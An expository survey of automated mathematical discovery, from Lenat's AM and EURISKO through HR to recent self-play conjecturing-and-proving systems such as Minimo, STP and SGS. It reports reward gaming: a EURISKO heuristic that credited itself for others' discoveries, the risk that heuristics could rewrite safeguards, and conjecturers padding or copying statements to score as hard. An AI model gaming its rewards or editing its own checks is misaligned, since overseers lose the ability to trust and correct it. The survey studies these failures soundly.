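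Lenat also tested AM by changing parts of it. When he set the worth of all 115 starting concepts to 200, AM made mostly the same major discoveries in the same order but took about three times as long. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks slowed it by a similar factor. So the discoveries didn't depend on finely tuned numbers, but they did depend on the starting concepts. Without equality, AM never reached numbers and spent its time producing dull results about different kinds of lists and bags. In another test, Lenat added basic concepts of plane geometry, such as point, line and triangle, without adding any heuristics. AM found congruent and similar triangles, which suggests that its heuristics weren't designed only to lead to arithmetic.

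### Why AM stalled

AM's work got worse as it moved away from its starting concepts. A typical run ended when memory ran out, after about 200 tasks and an hour of computing, but the decline began before then. Lenat blamed the decline on AM's inability to write good heuristics for the new concepts it defined. AM had to treat numbers, for instance, with rules meant for objects in general. Lenat described heuristics as compiled hindsight, which people can write down only after working in a field for some time. AM was also badly equipped to write its own because the "if" part of a heuristic could be almost any piece of Lisp code, which AM had no good way to analyze.

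Lenat later came to think that he had also misunderstood why AM worked. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and the computer scientist John Seely Brown argued that AM depended on a close match between Lisp and elementary mathematics. AM created new concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs. Short Lisp programs often define natural mathematical ideas, so a small change to one often produces another such idea.

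The step from equality to size is a good example. In Lisp, two lists can be defined as equal, roughly, if both are empty, or if their first elements are equal and the remaining lists are equal. If we delete the condition on the first elements, the definition tests whether two lists have the same length. If we delete the condition on the remaining lists instead, it tests whether they begin with the same element. AM's task 42 produced both concepts, along with some useless ones. A program that deleted one of the two conditions at random would have had a fair chance of discovering size.

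On this explanation, Lisp's designers deserve some of the credit for AM's discoveries that would otherwise go to its heuristics. The explanation also suggests that the language in which any later system writes its definitions matters. A concept one edit away in one language may be twenty edits away in another, where a search that makes small random changes will almost never find it.

### EURISKO and heuristics that rewrite heuristics

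Lenat's next program, EURISKO, tried to remove the obstacle that had stopped AM by developing new heuristics in the same way that AM had developed mathematical concepts. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that this was much harder than he had expected. AM's heuristics were large blocks of code, and small changes to them almost always produced rules that were useless or worse. He therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of slots, with separate slots for different types of condition and action and for records of how often the rule had succeeded. Changing one slot was then more likely to produce a sensible new rule. Each heuristic was a concept like any other, so EURISKO could use heuristics to examine, score and edit one another.

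In mathematics, EURISKO began with AM's set theory and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's had done. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 proved interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics. One was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once, which EURISKO derived from cases such as factoring, which is much slower than its inverse, multiplication. But Lenat writes that EURISKO found no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, although the lack of such heuristics had stopped AM. He suggests that mathematicians may have left little to find in these areas. That may be true of new theorems, but it doesn't explain why EURISKO failed to find the heuristics that mathematicians already use there.

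EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under a fixed budget. Each ship involves some fifty factors, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). EURISKO simulated battles and derived design rules from the differences between winning and losing fleets. Most competitors entered about 20 large ships. EURISKO entered 96, most of them slow and heavily armored, and won the American championship in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, but EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new design.

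Lenat says the program mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first such hit still left enough people to run the ship. Lenat gives himself 60% of the credit for the win. EURISKO ran for 1,300 hours, and about every twelve hours he went through the results, removed heuristics he thought were invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked.

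One heuristic that EURISKO created also exploited a loophole in the program's own scoring. Whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Its worth rose nearly to the maximum, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. Because heuristics could change the program's code, they could in principle change any safeguard as well, so Lenat eventually stopped them from changing a small part of the code. He had also stored the main control loop in a form that EURISKO could edit, hoping that the program would improve it, but the program's edits always introduced bugs.

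### What the reports leave open

The thesis presents AM as a simple loop that takes the top task, collects the relevant heuristics and runs them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) use AM as a case study of method in artificial intelligence, and argue that the techniques behind AM's impressive performance are obscure. They found that the published account did not match the program. For example, the account describes heuristics as separate rules, each attached to one concept, but some of the reasoning in the examples seems to need code it doesn't mention.

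Lenat conceded many of the details. He said that several rules in the published list were often one block of code in the program, so AM really had about 150 rules, some of them very large. But he maintained that the control loop was as simple as he had said and that the complexity was in the rules. He also said that a fundamental source of AM's power was its ability to write and test tiny Lisp programs, which the thesis had not explained in detail. His reply answers the suggestion that AM's success was fake, but it supports the complaint that nobody could rebuild the program from the description.

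The missing detail matters because the main question about AM is how much of its mathematics was already in its rules. Lenat says he refused to add any heuristic that would lead to only one discovery. Yet he knew about prime numbers when he wrote the heuristics, and he uses primes to explain the one that looks for inputs a function sends to extreme values, showing how it leads to them. He acknowledges that the heuristics and starting concepts in some sense encode what AM discovers. Lenat considered the natural test, removing heuristics one at a time to see which discoveries disappear, but didn't do it systematically. Each test would have taken an hour or two of computing, and the heuristics were so interwoven in the code that he couldn't easily trace what each one contributed.

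In the run described above, the user also gave AM better methods for finding square roots, factorizations and divisors, to replace its own slow ones. AM had already defined these concepts, but the new methods produced the many examples from which it formed its conjectures about primes.

Summaries of AM also make it sound more productive than Lenat's thesis does. In the thesis, he estimated that a run produced about 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers, all by his own judgment. A year later, he wrote in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovers hundreds of common concepts in one hour.

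The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a success in the sense that it showed novel and interesting behavior, but a "methodological failure" because nobody did the follow-up studies needed to explain that behavior. Both judgments seem fair. AM is good evidence that a few hundred rules can lead from sets to prime numbers. But the person who wrote it already knew about prime numbers, and a single program can't show whether rules written without that knowledge would have led to them too. Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise had not appeared.

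### HR: concepts with a construction history

HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, makes it much easier to see what people built into the program. In *Automated Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh represent each concept as a table of data. Division of whole numbers, for instance, is a table with a row for every n, a and b such that a × b = n. Production rules turn existing tables into new ones. According to the thesis *Automated theory formation in pure mathematics* (2001), HR has seven of these rules, all general enough to work in different areas of mathematics.

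*HR Background* shows how two of these rules produce the primes from a table that lists each number with its divisors. The "size" rule counts how often each number occurs in the first column. The number 1 occurs once, 2 and 3 occur twice, and 4 occurs three times. The "split" rule then keeps the numbers whose count is 2, which are the primes. HR records the old concept, the rule and its settings at each step, so it can reconstruct a definition from the history of the table. The history also shows that the primes are two steps from the divisors, which HR had from the start in this example, whereas AM gave no way to measure that distance so exactly.

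Seven rules applied to each other's results soon produce more tables than a program can explore, so HR needs an interestingness measure. It scores concepts on several properties:

- **Novelty:** how rarely other concepts sort the examples into the same groups.
- **Parsimony:** how small the table is.
- **Applicability:** how many of the examples the concept says something about.
- **Comprehensibility:** how few steps the definition takes.
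- **Productivity:** how often attempts to build on the concept have given something new.

These scores can conflict. "Even prime number" has a tiny table, so it scores well on parsimony, but it applies only to 2. HR combines the scores using weights that somebody has to choose, and different weights send the search in different directions.

HR also goes beyond AM by trying to prove or disprove its conjectures. If a new concept has the same table as an old one, HR conjectures that their definitions are equivalent. In *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh connect HR to OTTER, an automated prover, and MACE, a program that searches for finite counterexamples. A conjecture that OTTER proves becomes a theorem. If MACE finds a counterexample, HR can add it to the tables, where it may separate concepts that had looked identical. A counterexample finder is meant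 to catch errors like AM's mistake about perfect squares. HR also uses the theorems and proofs about a concept to help estimate how interesting it is, which affects the search. With OTTER and MACE, HR could build theories from just the axioms of finite algebras, such as groups.

In an early paper on HR, the program's concepts have scores, but they also have a purpose, which is to tell groups apart. For example, there are two different groups with four elements. In one, every element is its own inverse, and in the other, only two are. A program whose only concept is size can't distinguish these groups, but it can once it defines the number of elements that are their own inverses. Telling groups apart is therefore a reason to add a definition before anyone has used it in a proof.

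In number theory, HR's concepts became sequences of whole numbers, and its developers submitted some to the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which excludes random sequences and many dull ones. The best known are the refactorable numbers, whose number of divisors is itself one of their divisors. The first few are 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 24; 12, for example, has six divisors, and 6 divides 12. One neat theorem about them is that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. Its number of divisors divides an odd number, so it must be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors, because the divisors of n pair up as d and n/d except when d is the square root of n. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined the same numbers in 1990, under the name tau numbers, but HR's developers didn't know this. HR's rediscovery is therefore more convincing than AM's rediscovery of primes,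 because its developers couldn't have steered the program towards a concept they didn't know.

People still decide a great deal before HR starts. According to *Using HR*, a guide to the program, a user can supply axioms, initial concepts, ways of generating examples, the choice of production rules and the search settings, and HR can do more with more information. HR doesn't get better at inventing concepts with practice. It can learn which concepts have been more productive, but its production rules and scoring method stay as people wrote them. FERMAT, a recent system described in a later section, recasts HR's task as a learning problem.

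## Experiments that train on their own conjectures with a fixed vocabulary

Minimo, by Poesia and colleagues, has the opposite strengths to HR. It gets better with practice at both proposing and proving statements, but it never adds a lemma or a definition. Later systems also train on their own conjectures, but they work in Lean and use language models already trained on a great deal of mathematics. A recurring problem is that a conjecturer trained to propose difficult statements can start proposing ones that are difficult only because they are long or convoluted.

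### How an untrained network writes valid statements

Minimo uses one Transformer, the design behind most language models, as its conjecturer, policy and value function. The network is small, with about 8.5 million parameters that start out random.

Without constraints, a random network would almost never write a meaningful statement, so Minimo uses constrained decoding. At each step, a program determines which continuations could still lead to a valid statement, and the network chooses only among those. The program relies on types, which record what kind of thing each expression is. In Minimo's arithmetic, 0 is a natural number, the successor function s turns one natural number into another, and the equals sign combines two natural numbers into a proposition.

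Once the network has started an equation between numbers, the next item must be a natural number. It can be 0 or an expression that begins with s, + or ×, but not another equation. If the network puts s(0) on one side and 0 on the other, the result is 1 = 0, which is false but well-formed, so the prover can attempt it.

The same procedure handles "if" and "for all". It works for any axioms written in this form because the axioms' types determine what is allowed. Minimo abandons a statement that is still unfinished after 150 tokens, which happens in fewer than 10% of cases.

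### Searching for proofs in Peano

The search takes place in Peano, a proof environment that Poesia and Noah Goodman had developed earlier. A later section covers its learned proof tactics. At each position, Peano keeps a list of known facts and a list of remaining goals. A forward step derives a new fact from the known ones. A backward step replaces a goal with others that together imply it. Induction, for example, is a backward step that replaces a goal about all natural numbers with one about 0 and another about getting from n to n + 1.

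Peano lists every legal step at each position, so the network only has to rank them. Minimo explores these steps with Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use, and stops the search for a conjecture's proof after 1,000 expansions of the tree. When a search succeeds, the policy trains on the steps of the proof, and the value function trains on positions from the proof as successes and on a random selection of other positions as failures.

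Minimo also uses a proof to measure how hard the conjecture was. The measure is the proof's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives to the whole proof. Lower values mean harder proofs, and Poesia and colleagues confirm that tree search tends to take longer to find them. If the policy gives each of four steps a probability of one half, the proof has a probability of 1/16 and a log-likelihood of about −2.8. With eight such steps, the figures are 1/256 and about −5.5. Every extra step lowers the log-likelihood, so a proof can count as hard because it is long, even if each step is routine.

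After each round, Minimo labels the 10% of proofs with the lowest likelihood "hard", the 50% with the highest likelihood "trivial", and the rest "easy". The conjecturer trains on the statements with these labels, and Minimo then prompts it for hard statements. The labels are relative to the latest batch, so the standard for "hard" should rise as the prover improves.

### Learning from failed searches

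The prover proves only about 10–20% of the first batch of conjectures. Many of the others are false, and a search that times out gives the network no information about what is true. Hindsight relabeling uses these failed searches for training.

Poesia and colleagues give the example of the conjecture 2 + 1 = 0, which no search can prove. Forward steps that apply the axioms for addition can still derive 2 + 1 = 3 during the search. Minimo then relabels the search with 2 + 1 = 3 as its goal. It starts from the position where the new fact appeared and goes back up the search tree until it reaches a backward step, because the goal was different before that step. It removes any steps that the new fact doesn't depend on. It also discards facts it has already seen, since otherwise the training data would contain many copies of 0 = 0.

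The resulting statements train both the conjecturer and the prover. Each has a proof, so Minimo can compute the proof's log-likelihood and use it to label the statement's difficulty. A single search can supply hundreds of new true statements, even if the original conjecture was false.

### What five rounds of training achieved

Poesia and colleagues tested Minimo on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. Their group axioms include ab = ba, so the last domain covers only commutative groups. Each run had five rounds of 200 conjectures and took 8 to 16 hours on one graphics processor, which is very little compute by current standards. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds.

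In all three domains, the conjectures became harder from round to round, as measured by any fixed earlier policy. Later policies also gave higher probabilities to proofs of new conjectures than earlier policies did, although the gains shrank in the final rounds. The proofs of generated conjectures, excluding statements found by relabeling, grew as follows.

| Domain | Average steps, first round | Average steps, last round | Longest proof, first round | Longest proof, last round |
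|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2.67 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 | 4.21 | 5 | 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 | 3.35 | 4 | 7 |

Without hindsight relabeling, the provable conjectures became easy in every domain and stayed easy. In arithmetic, the share of conjectures that Minimo proved rose sharply, but mainly because the conjecturer added unnecessary assumptions to conclusions such as 0 = 0. With relabeling, the share fell in the later rounds, yet the prover kept getting better at external arithmetic problems. A conjecturer can raise the percentage of conjectures proved by proposing trivial statements, so that percentage is a poor measure of progress.

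The outside problems came from a list of propositional logic theorems in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to prove facts about arithmetic in Lean. Minimo didn't train on either set, and it had 2,000 expansions per problem. Its success rate on both rose during training. Only the policy from the last round proved that (A and B) → C implies A → (B → C), that "if and only if" is transitive, and that s(n) + m = s(n + m), which requires induction on m rather than n. Its proof of the arithmetic fact takes 12 steps in the inductive case, three of which derive equations of the form a = a. A proof written by a person takes seven.

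These results show that training on self-made conjectures can help with problems that people care about, but the tests are small and some items are very easy. The paper reports 35 Kleene theorems, but its appendix lists 30, three of which are identical to axioms that Minimo already had. One of the ten game levels is to prove that x × y + z equals itself. Poesia and colleagues chose only game levels that don't refer to earlier lemmas, because Minimo has to start every proof from the axioms. This choice is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out the problems for which a library would matter.

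### Harder conjectures that were only longer

In group theory, the early conjectures included trivial statements such as e = e, where e is the identity element, which leaves any element unchanged when multiplied by it. The conjecture with the longest proof in the last round was this one:

For every g, if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Its proof takes nine steps, but multiplying by e changes nothing, so the conclusion simplifies to e = (g⁻¹)², which is the same as the assumption. Over five rounds of training, the conjectures had gone from "e equals itself" to a statement that reduces to "if A, then A".

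Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the fixed library. Without lemmas, proofs of deeper results soon become too long for the search, and the conjecturer can make its statements harder only by making them longer. They add that a growing library would make Peano very slow, because it lists every legal step and would have many lemmas to consider. Minimo would then need premise selection, which it would have to learn from its own proofs because it has no human ones.

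Another possible explanation is the way Minimo measures difficulty. The log-likelihood doesn't distinguish nine routine simplifications from nine steps that each need an idea. The difficulty labels are also relative. Padded statements become easier once the policy has learned to remove multiplications by e, but if the whole batch is padded, the longest statements will still count as hard. If this is the main cause, a library alone won't solve the problem. Evidence on this comes from UseFor, which adds a library to Minimo and is described in the next section, and from Lean, where provers can cite everything in Mathlib.

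### The same loop in Lean

Dong and Ma (2025) applied joint conjecturing and proving to a pretrained model in *STP* ("Self-play Theorem Prover"), mainly because ordinary training on a list of unproved theorems runs out of correct proofs to learn from. In one experiment with Isabelle, a proof system similar to Lean, a partly trained model generated 2.5 million proofs for 79,000 unproved statements, and only 131 were correct. But the model proved at least 47% of the conjectures it generated, which gave it far more to learn from.

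STP's conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof, and a lemma from that proof, and then writes a related statement. It first learns this task from Mathlib, using pairs of theorems from the same file whose proofs use the same lemma. The prover then makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and each unproved theorem in the training set. A conjecture becomes training data for the conjecturer only if it meets several conditions:

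- The prover succeeds in at least one attempt but no more than a quarter of them, so between one and eight times out of 32.
- The successful proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer was given.
- The shortest proof is not too short compared with the statement. STP discards the lowest 20% by this ratio, to remove complicated statements with simple proofs.

Finally, STP gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the theorems it has not yet proved. Otherwise the conjecturer could settle on whichever topic best satisfied the other conditions.

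Dong and Ma explain that STP needed such a careful reward because it runs for about 50 rounds, compared with Minimo's five. Minimo also selects each step from a finite list, while a Lean prover has infinitely many possible steps. They considered hindsight relabeling but argue that statements recovered from failed searches are probably easier than the original goals, in which case relabeling would speed up training without raising the level the prover can reach. In Minimo, relabeling did keep the conjectures from becoming easy, but Minimo had no outside goals to compare them with.

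In Lean, STP generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 statements translated from ordinary mathematical language, compared with about 13% for the best earlier method. Many of the remaining statements are false or lack assumptions. Dong and Ma examined 20 of them by hand, found 13 unprovable, and estimated that the highest possible score is between 39% and 69%. On miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems, STP solved 65.0% with 3,200 attempts per problem. On PutnamBench, a set of harder undergraduate competition problems, it solved 8 of 644.

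These were leading results for models that write a whole proof at once, but later systems score higher. A model card on AlphaNeural reports that OProver-32B solves 93.3% of miniF2F and 11.3% of PutnamBench with only 32 attempts. OProver retrieves earlier proofs and revises its own in response to Lean's error messages, and according to the card, most of the benefit comes from this feedback. The rise in scores since STP is therefore not in itself evidence that training on self-made conjectures helps.

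Dong and Ma chose three of STP's conjectures to show their quality. One starts from the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, and extends it to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ. Another generalizes a theorem by replacing a particular number in an infinite sum with a variable. The third starts from the fact that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, and proposes that the remainder when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1 is at most 1. But the remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is weaker than the theorem it came from. All three use concepts already in Mathlib. STP trains on its proofs but doesn't add the conjectures to a library that later proofs can cite.

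### Conjectures that satisfy the reward but teach little

STP's filters did not fully solve the problem of keeping conjectures useful. *LeanConjecturer* (2025), which describes another conjecture generator, notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on certain topics even when the starting theorems are varied. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied such systems in much longer training runs. Their Stanford group includes both of STP's authors.

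The SGS system is designed to solve a fixed set of 3,323 problems. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer proposes an easier related one. A third copy of the language model, called the Guide, scores each proposal by how relevant it is to the target and how cleanly it is stated. The conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score, which is 0 if the prover never succeeds or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30%, and otherwise is the prover's failure rate.

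When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, more than 80% of the conjectures eventually took the form "A or B or C or …", compared with fewer than 10% of the target problems. The conjectures also had conclusions nearly ten times as long. Such statements get good difficulty scores, probably because "A or B or C" is true whenever one part is true, but the prover still has to find out which. Without the Guide, the prover solved many more conjectures but fewer target problems.

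This result supports the second explanation for Minimo's padded statements. The prover in SGS could use Mathlib's lemmas and definitions and had learned from pretraining when to use them, but rewarding difficulty still led to artificially complex statements. A richer vocabulary may even give a conjecturer more ways to complicate a statement.

The Guide prevented the collapse but improved the final result only modestly. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to their results to estimate what share of the problems each version would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Basing conjectures on unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. When they removed both the Guide and the target problems from the conjecturer's instructions, the conjecturer still produced many difficult conjectures, but these gave no improvement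 over training on the target problems alone. This is discouraging for systems that start from axioms, because they have no target problems to keep their conjectures relevant.

The Guide's instructions also reflect human judgment. Bailey and colleagues developed them by running the system for a long time, looking at the conjectures, and telling the Guide to penalize the flaws they noticed. The final instructions favored simple conclusions without redundant assumptions. A system without a pretrained model would need another source for such preferences. Even with a pretrained model, Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones will change as the prover improves.

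SGS can also fail because of the prover. With one common training method, the prover soon gave nearly the same answer in every attempt, so it proved most conjectures either always or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Training only on correct proofs of problems the prover solves at most half the time avoided this.

After enough training, SGS's 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the target problems than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts per problem. But the smaller model had trained on these same problems and by then had produced about 1,900 outputs per problem, including its work on conjectures. The comparison shows how much a long run can add to a small model, but not that the small model had become the better prover in general. In a more direct comparison, SGS also overtook STP after about a million outputs.

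*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty score with an estimate of what the prover would learn. Training on a proof moves the network's parameters in some direction. CompassPlay gives a conjecture a higher reward the more closely its proof's direction matches that of a reference proof. In the Lean experiments, the reference was the prover's own proof of the theorem the conjecture was based on. The conjecturer could see that theorem, and copying it was the surest way to match the direction. By round 75, 96% of the eligible conjectures were near-copies, and many differed from the original only in variable names.

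CompassPlay suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original. With 40% less computing time, it then solved as many target theorems as a system with a plain difficulty reward had solved after 150 rounds, although each method was run only once. So a reward that seems closer to the real aim than difficulty can also be exploited, and people again fixed the problem by adding a rule after seeing what had gone wrong.

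### When random conjecturing leads to exponential growth

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) ask when a loop of this kind is guaranteed to keep expanding. They treat theorems as points in a graph and connect those that are about equally hard for any prover of the kind they study. The conjecturer picks a random neighbor of a theorem the prover has learned, and the prover tries to prove it. Successful proofs become the training data for the next round.

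Their guarantee rests on five assumptions, in which p is a fixed success rate between 0 and 1:

1. **Starting data.** There is an initial supply of theorems with known proofs.
2. **Training.** Given enough examples from any collection of theorems with known proofs, training yields a prover that succeeds with probability at least p on all but a small fraction ε of the collection.
3. **Continuity.** Between neighboring theorems, the success rate of any prover of this kind differs by at most p/2.
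4. **Access to neighbors.** The system can list the neighbors of any theorem.
5. **Connectivity.** The graph is infinite, and every finite set of theorems has many lines leading out of it. For a conjecturer that picks neighbors with equal probability, there must be a constant κ such that the number of lines leaving a set, multiplied by κ, is at least the sum of its members' numbers of neighbors.

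The first four assumptions keep the loop going. A prover that succeeds on a theorem with probability p succeeds on each neighbor with probability at least p/2, so a reasonable number of attempts will produce a proof to train on. The fifth ensures that the random walk keeps reaching new theorems instead of returning to old ones. If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), then with high probability the number of theorems that the prover has learned after t rounds is at least a constant times

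((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ.

For example, if the graph is a tree in which every theorem has three neighbors, a connected set of n theorems has n + 2 lines leading out. Its members have 3n neighbors in total, so κ = 3 is enough. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed growth is about 10% per round, which doubles the number of theorems roughly every seven rounds. If the theorems instead form a single chain, a stretch of n theorems has only two lines leading out, so no value of κ works for every n, and the walk can reach at most two new theorems per round.

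The assumptions about the prover are demanding. The second requires the same kind of network to learn every collection that the walk reaches, no matter how long the proofs become. Minimo's shrinking gains suggest that this may not hold, although five rounds are too few to tell. The third must hold for every prover of the chosen kind. A large language model could memorize a proof of one theorem without learning to prove its neighbor, and if the class of provers includes such a model, the two theorems can't be neighbors. Taken literally, the third assumption could remove most lines from the graph. A weaker version that covers only the provers training is likely to produce would be more plausible, but the proof would need to change.

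Even if all five assumptions hold, the new theorems may be worthless. For example, suppose g is an element of a group, and we repeatedly multiply the left side of g = g by the identity e, either on the left or on the right. After n multiplications there are 2ⁿ statements, which form a branching tree like the one above. If one more multiplication by e hardly affects any prover's success rate, the theorem guarantees exponential growth, even though the prover learns only to remove e.

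### Measuring diversity

Chen and Li recognize that maximizing the number of theorems proved is not a sufficient goal, and they cite the elaborate conjectures in Minimo and STP as a reason to look for a better one. They propose instead to count all the theorems within a small number of steps, τ, of something the prover can prove. A prover that can prove six theorems in one region of the graph has fewer others within τ steps than a prover that can prove three in each of two regions.

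Since this count is hard to maximize directly, they use a measure of the training data that gives a lower bound for it. Take a random theorem from the training data and make τ random moves from it. Let q(x) be the probability of ending at theorem x, and let π(x) be the probability of being at x after a very long walk. The diversity is then

1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x)),

where the sum runs over all theorems. If a long walk is equally likely to end at any of N theorems, and the short one is equally likely to end at any of m, this equals m/N. It is therefore roughly the fraction of the graph that the training data brings within reach.

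Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses among neighbors to increase this measure, which favors moves out of crowded regions. They analyze graphs made of tight clusters of M theorems each, where each theorem has links to r other clusters. If M is much larger than r², they prove that the improved conjecturer spreads across the clusters faster by a factor of at least a constant times M/r². They also show how a network could learn the similarities between theorems that this method needs. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unknown whether real theorems form such clusters.

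In the tree of statements about g, padded variants of a theorem count as diverse under this measure, because each move leads to further variants that count as different theorems. The measure would limit padding if these variants formed a tight cluster with few ways out. Chen and Li note that under their fifth assumption, every finite set of theorems is diverse in this sense. The problem is that the graph records how hard theorems are for provers, but not whether two theorems express the same idea.

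### What happens if the vocabulary changes

Chen and Li's framework doesn't directly cover a system that adds to its own library. They acknowledge that it leaves out even simple combinations of two results, such as proposing X → Z after proving X → Y and Y → Z, because their conjecturer starts from one theorem at a time. The conjecturer also follows the same rule in every round, regardless of what the prover has learned.

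The guarantee assumes that the graph stays the same throughout training, but new definitions can change the lines between theorems. They need not add any theorems, since the graph could include statements in every possible extended vocabulary from the start. In the framework, a prover's chance of success depends only on the prover and the statement. In practice it also depends on the library, because a good definition can shorten many statements and make many proofs easier at once. Theorems that were far apart may become neighbors, as theorems about different kinds of limits did once mathematicians had filters.

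One could fix this by making each point of the graph a pair of a statement and a library, so that adding a definition counts as a move. But under the fourth assumption, the system would then already have a list of possible definitions, when finding good ones is the main unsolved problem. Under the third, each new definition could change the prover's success rate only slightly, which rules out any definition that makes a hopeless problem easy in one move.

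Counting theorems would also become even less informative. A system that introduced ten new names for 0 could turn one theorem that mentions 0 once into eleven, without proving anything new. Anyone developing a theory of growth for systems that add definitions would at least have to translate theorems back into the original vocabulary before counting them, and credit a definition only when it lets the prover prove theorems that it could not otherwise have proved with the same amount of search.

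## Experiments from axioms in which the lemma library grows

Ota and colleagues built a small learned prover that adds lemmas to its library but leaves its definitions unchanged. It starts from the three axioms of the Hilbert system and modus ponens, and some of the theorems it finds become new moves in later searches.

### How a theorem becomes a move

This prover has a policy but no conjecturer. It takes its goals from a goal buffer, a growing list of every theorem it has reached, which random play fills at the start. Each attempt at a proof, called an episode, then goes as follows:

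1. The program draws a goal from the buffer, with every theorem equally likely.
2. The policy reads the goal and the current stack and chooses a move. It makes at most seven moves, and a filter blocks illegal ones.
3. Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem, even if it isn't the goal. The program adds it to the buffer.
4. The moves that led to the theorem become training examples for proving it.

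For example, if the stack holds a single formula after the first, third and seventh moves, the episode yields three theorems and 1 + 3 + 7 = 11 training examples. The program discards the examples after each round of training but keeps the theorems in the buffer.

Every goal in the buffer already has a proof, so this prover spends no time on false statements, which took up much of Minimo's early effort. But the buffer gains new theorems only from episodes that reach a statement other than their goal, so a policy that always went straight to its goal would discover very little.

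A generation consists of 25 such rounds. At the end, the program picks a few theorems from the buffer and adds a move for each, called Thm1, Thm2 and so on, which puts the theorem on the stack as if it were an axiom. Because the list of moves has changed, Ota and colleagues train a new network from scratch in the next generation. Only the library carries over, which makes it easier to attribute later discoveries to the lemmas.

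### Keeping what is hard to prove again

To choose the lemmas, the program first drops every theorem that is a special case of another. It ranks the rest by reprovability, an estimate of how reliably the current policy can prove a theorem again, and keeps those with the lowest scores. If the program has drawn a theorem as a goal n times and proved it in m of those episodes, the score is

(m + 1) / (n + 2).

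Suppose the program drew one theorem 50 times and proved it four times, and drew another twice and failed both times. Their scores are 5/52, or about 0.10, and 1/4, so the first theorem has priority. The raw success rates, 8% and 0%, would give the second theorem priority, but two failures are weak evidence of difficulty, and the added 1 and 2 reduce their effect on the ranking.

A stored theorem is meant to replace a difficult part of a proof with one step. A similar rule appears in *Iterative Lemma Usage*, notes from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for automated provers. One method in the notes discards earlier lemmas that are easy to prove.

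The conjecturers in the previous section aimed for difficulty and learned to write long or convoluted statements. The limit of seven moves gives some protection against this, since no theorem can be hard merely because its proof takes dozens of steps. The generality filter gives less protection. If T is a theorem, then so is D → T for any formula D, and the filter usually lets it through, despite the unnecessary premise, because it is usually not a special case of T.

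The score also becomes less precise as the buffer grows. A generation has 204,800 episodes, so with 20,000 theorems in the buffer, the program would draw each one about ten times on average. A theorem that it never reproved would then score about 1/12, and many theorems would have nearly the same score.

### Six generations of seven-move proofs

Ota and colleagues ran six generations, each with 25 rounds of 8,192 episodes. They added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 lemmas after successive generations, for a total of 38. They almost certainly chose these numbers themselves, because the method selects a fixed number of top-ranked theorems, so the decline probably doesn't show that the prover was running out of useful lemmas. No search followed the sixth generation, so lemmas added then would not have been used.

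The prover discovered tens of thousands of theorems, and its design implies that nearly all of them depended on the library. Each axiom or lemma adds one formula to the stack, and each use of modus ponens removes one, so a seven-move proof has at most four axioms or lemmas and three uses of modus ponens. The table lists the resulting limits.

| Generation | Lemmas available | Possible proofs of up to seven moves | Longest possible proof with lemmas written out |
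|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 471 | 7 moves |
| 2 | 20 | 1.4 million | 31 moves |
| 3 | 30 | 6.0 million | 127 moves |
| 4 | 35 | 10.5 million | 511 moves |
| 5 | 37 | 12.9 million | 2,047 moves |
| 6 | 38 | 14.3 million | 8,191 moves |

These are upper bounds, because modus ponens can't be applied to many of the combinations. In the first generation, there are far fewer possible proofs than episodes, so a program could have tried them all without learning anything. From the second generation on, there are more possible proofs than episodes, so the policy has to choose which ones to try.

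The library made the growth possible, but it was needed partly because the episodes were so short. A prover without lemmas could have used longer episodes instead. Ota and colleagues don't report testing this, or testing a different rule for choosing lemmas, so their results don't show how much the library or the reprovability score contributed.

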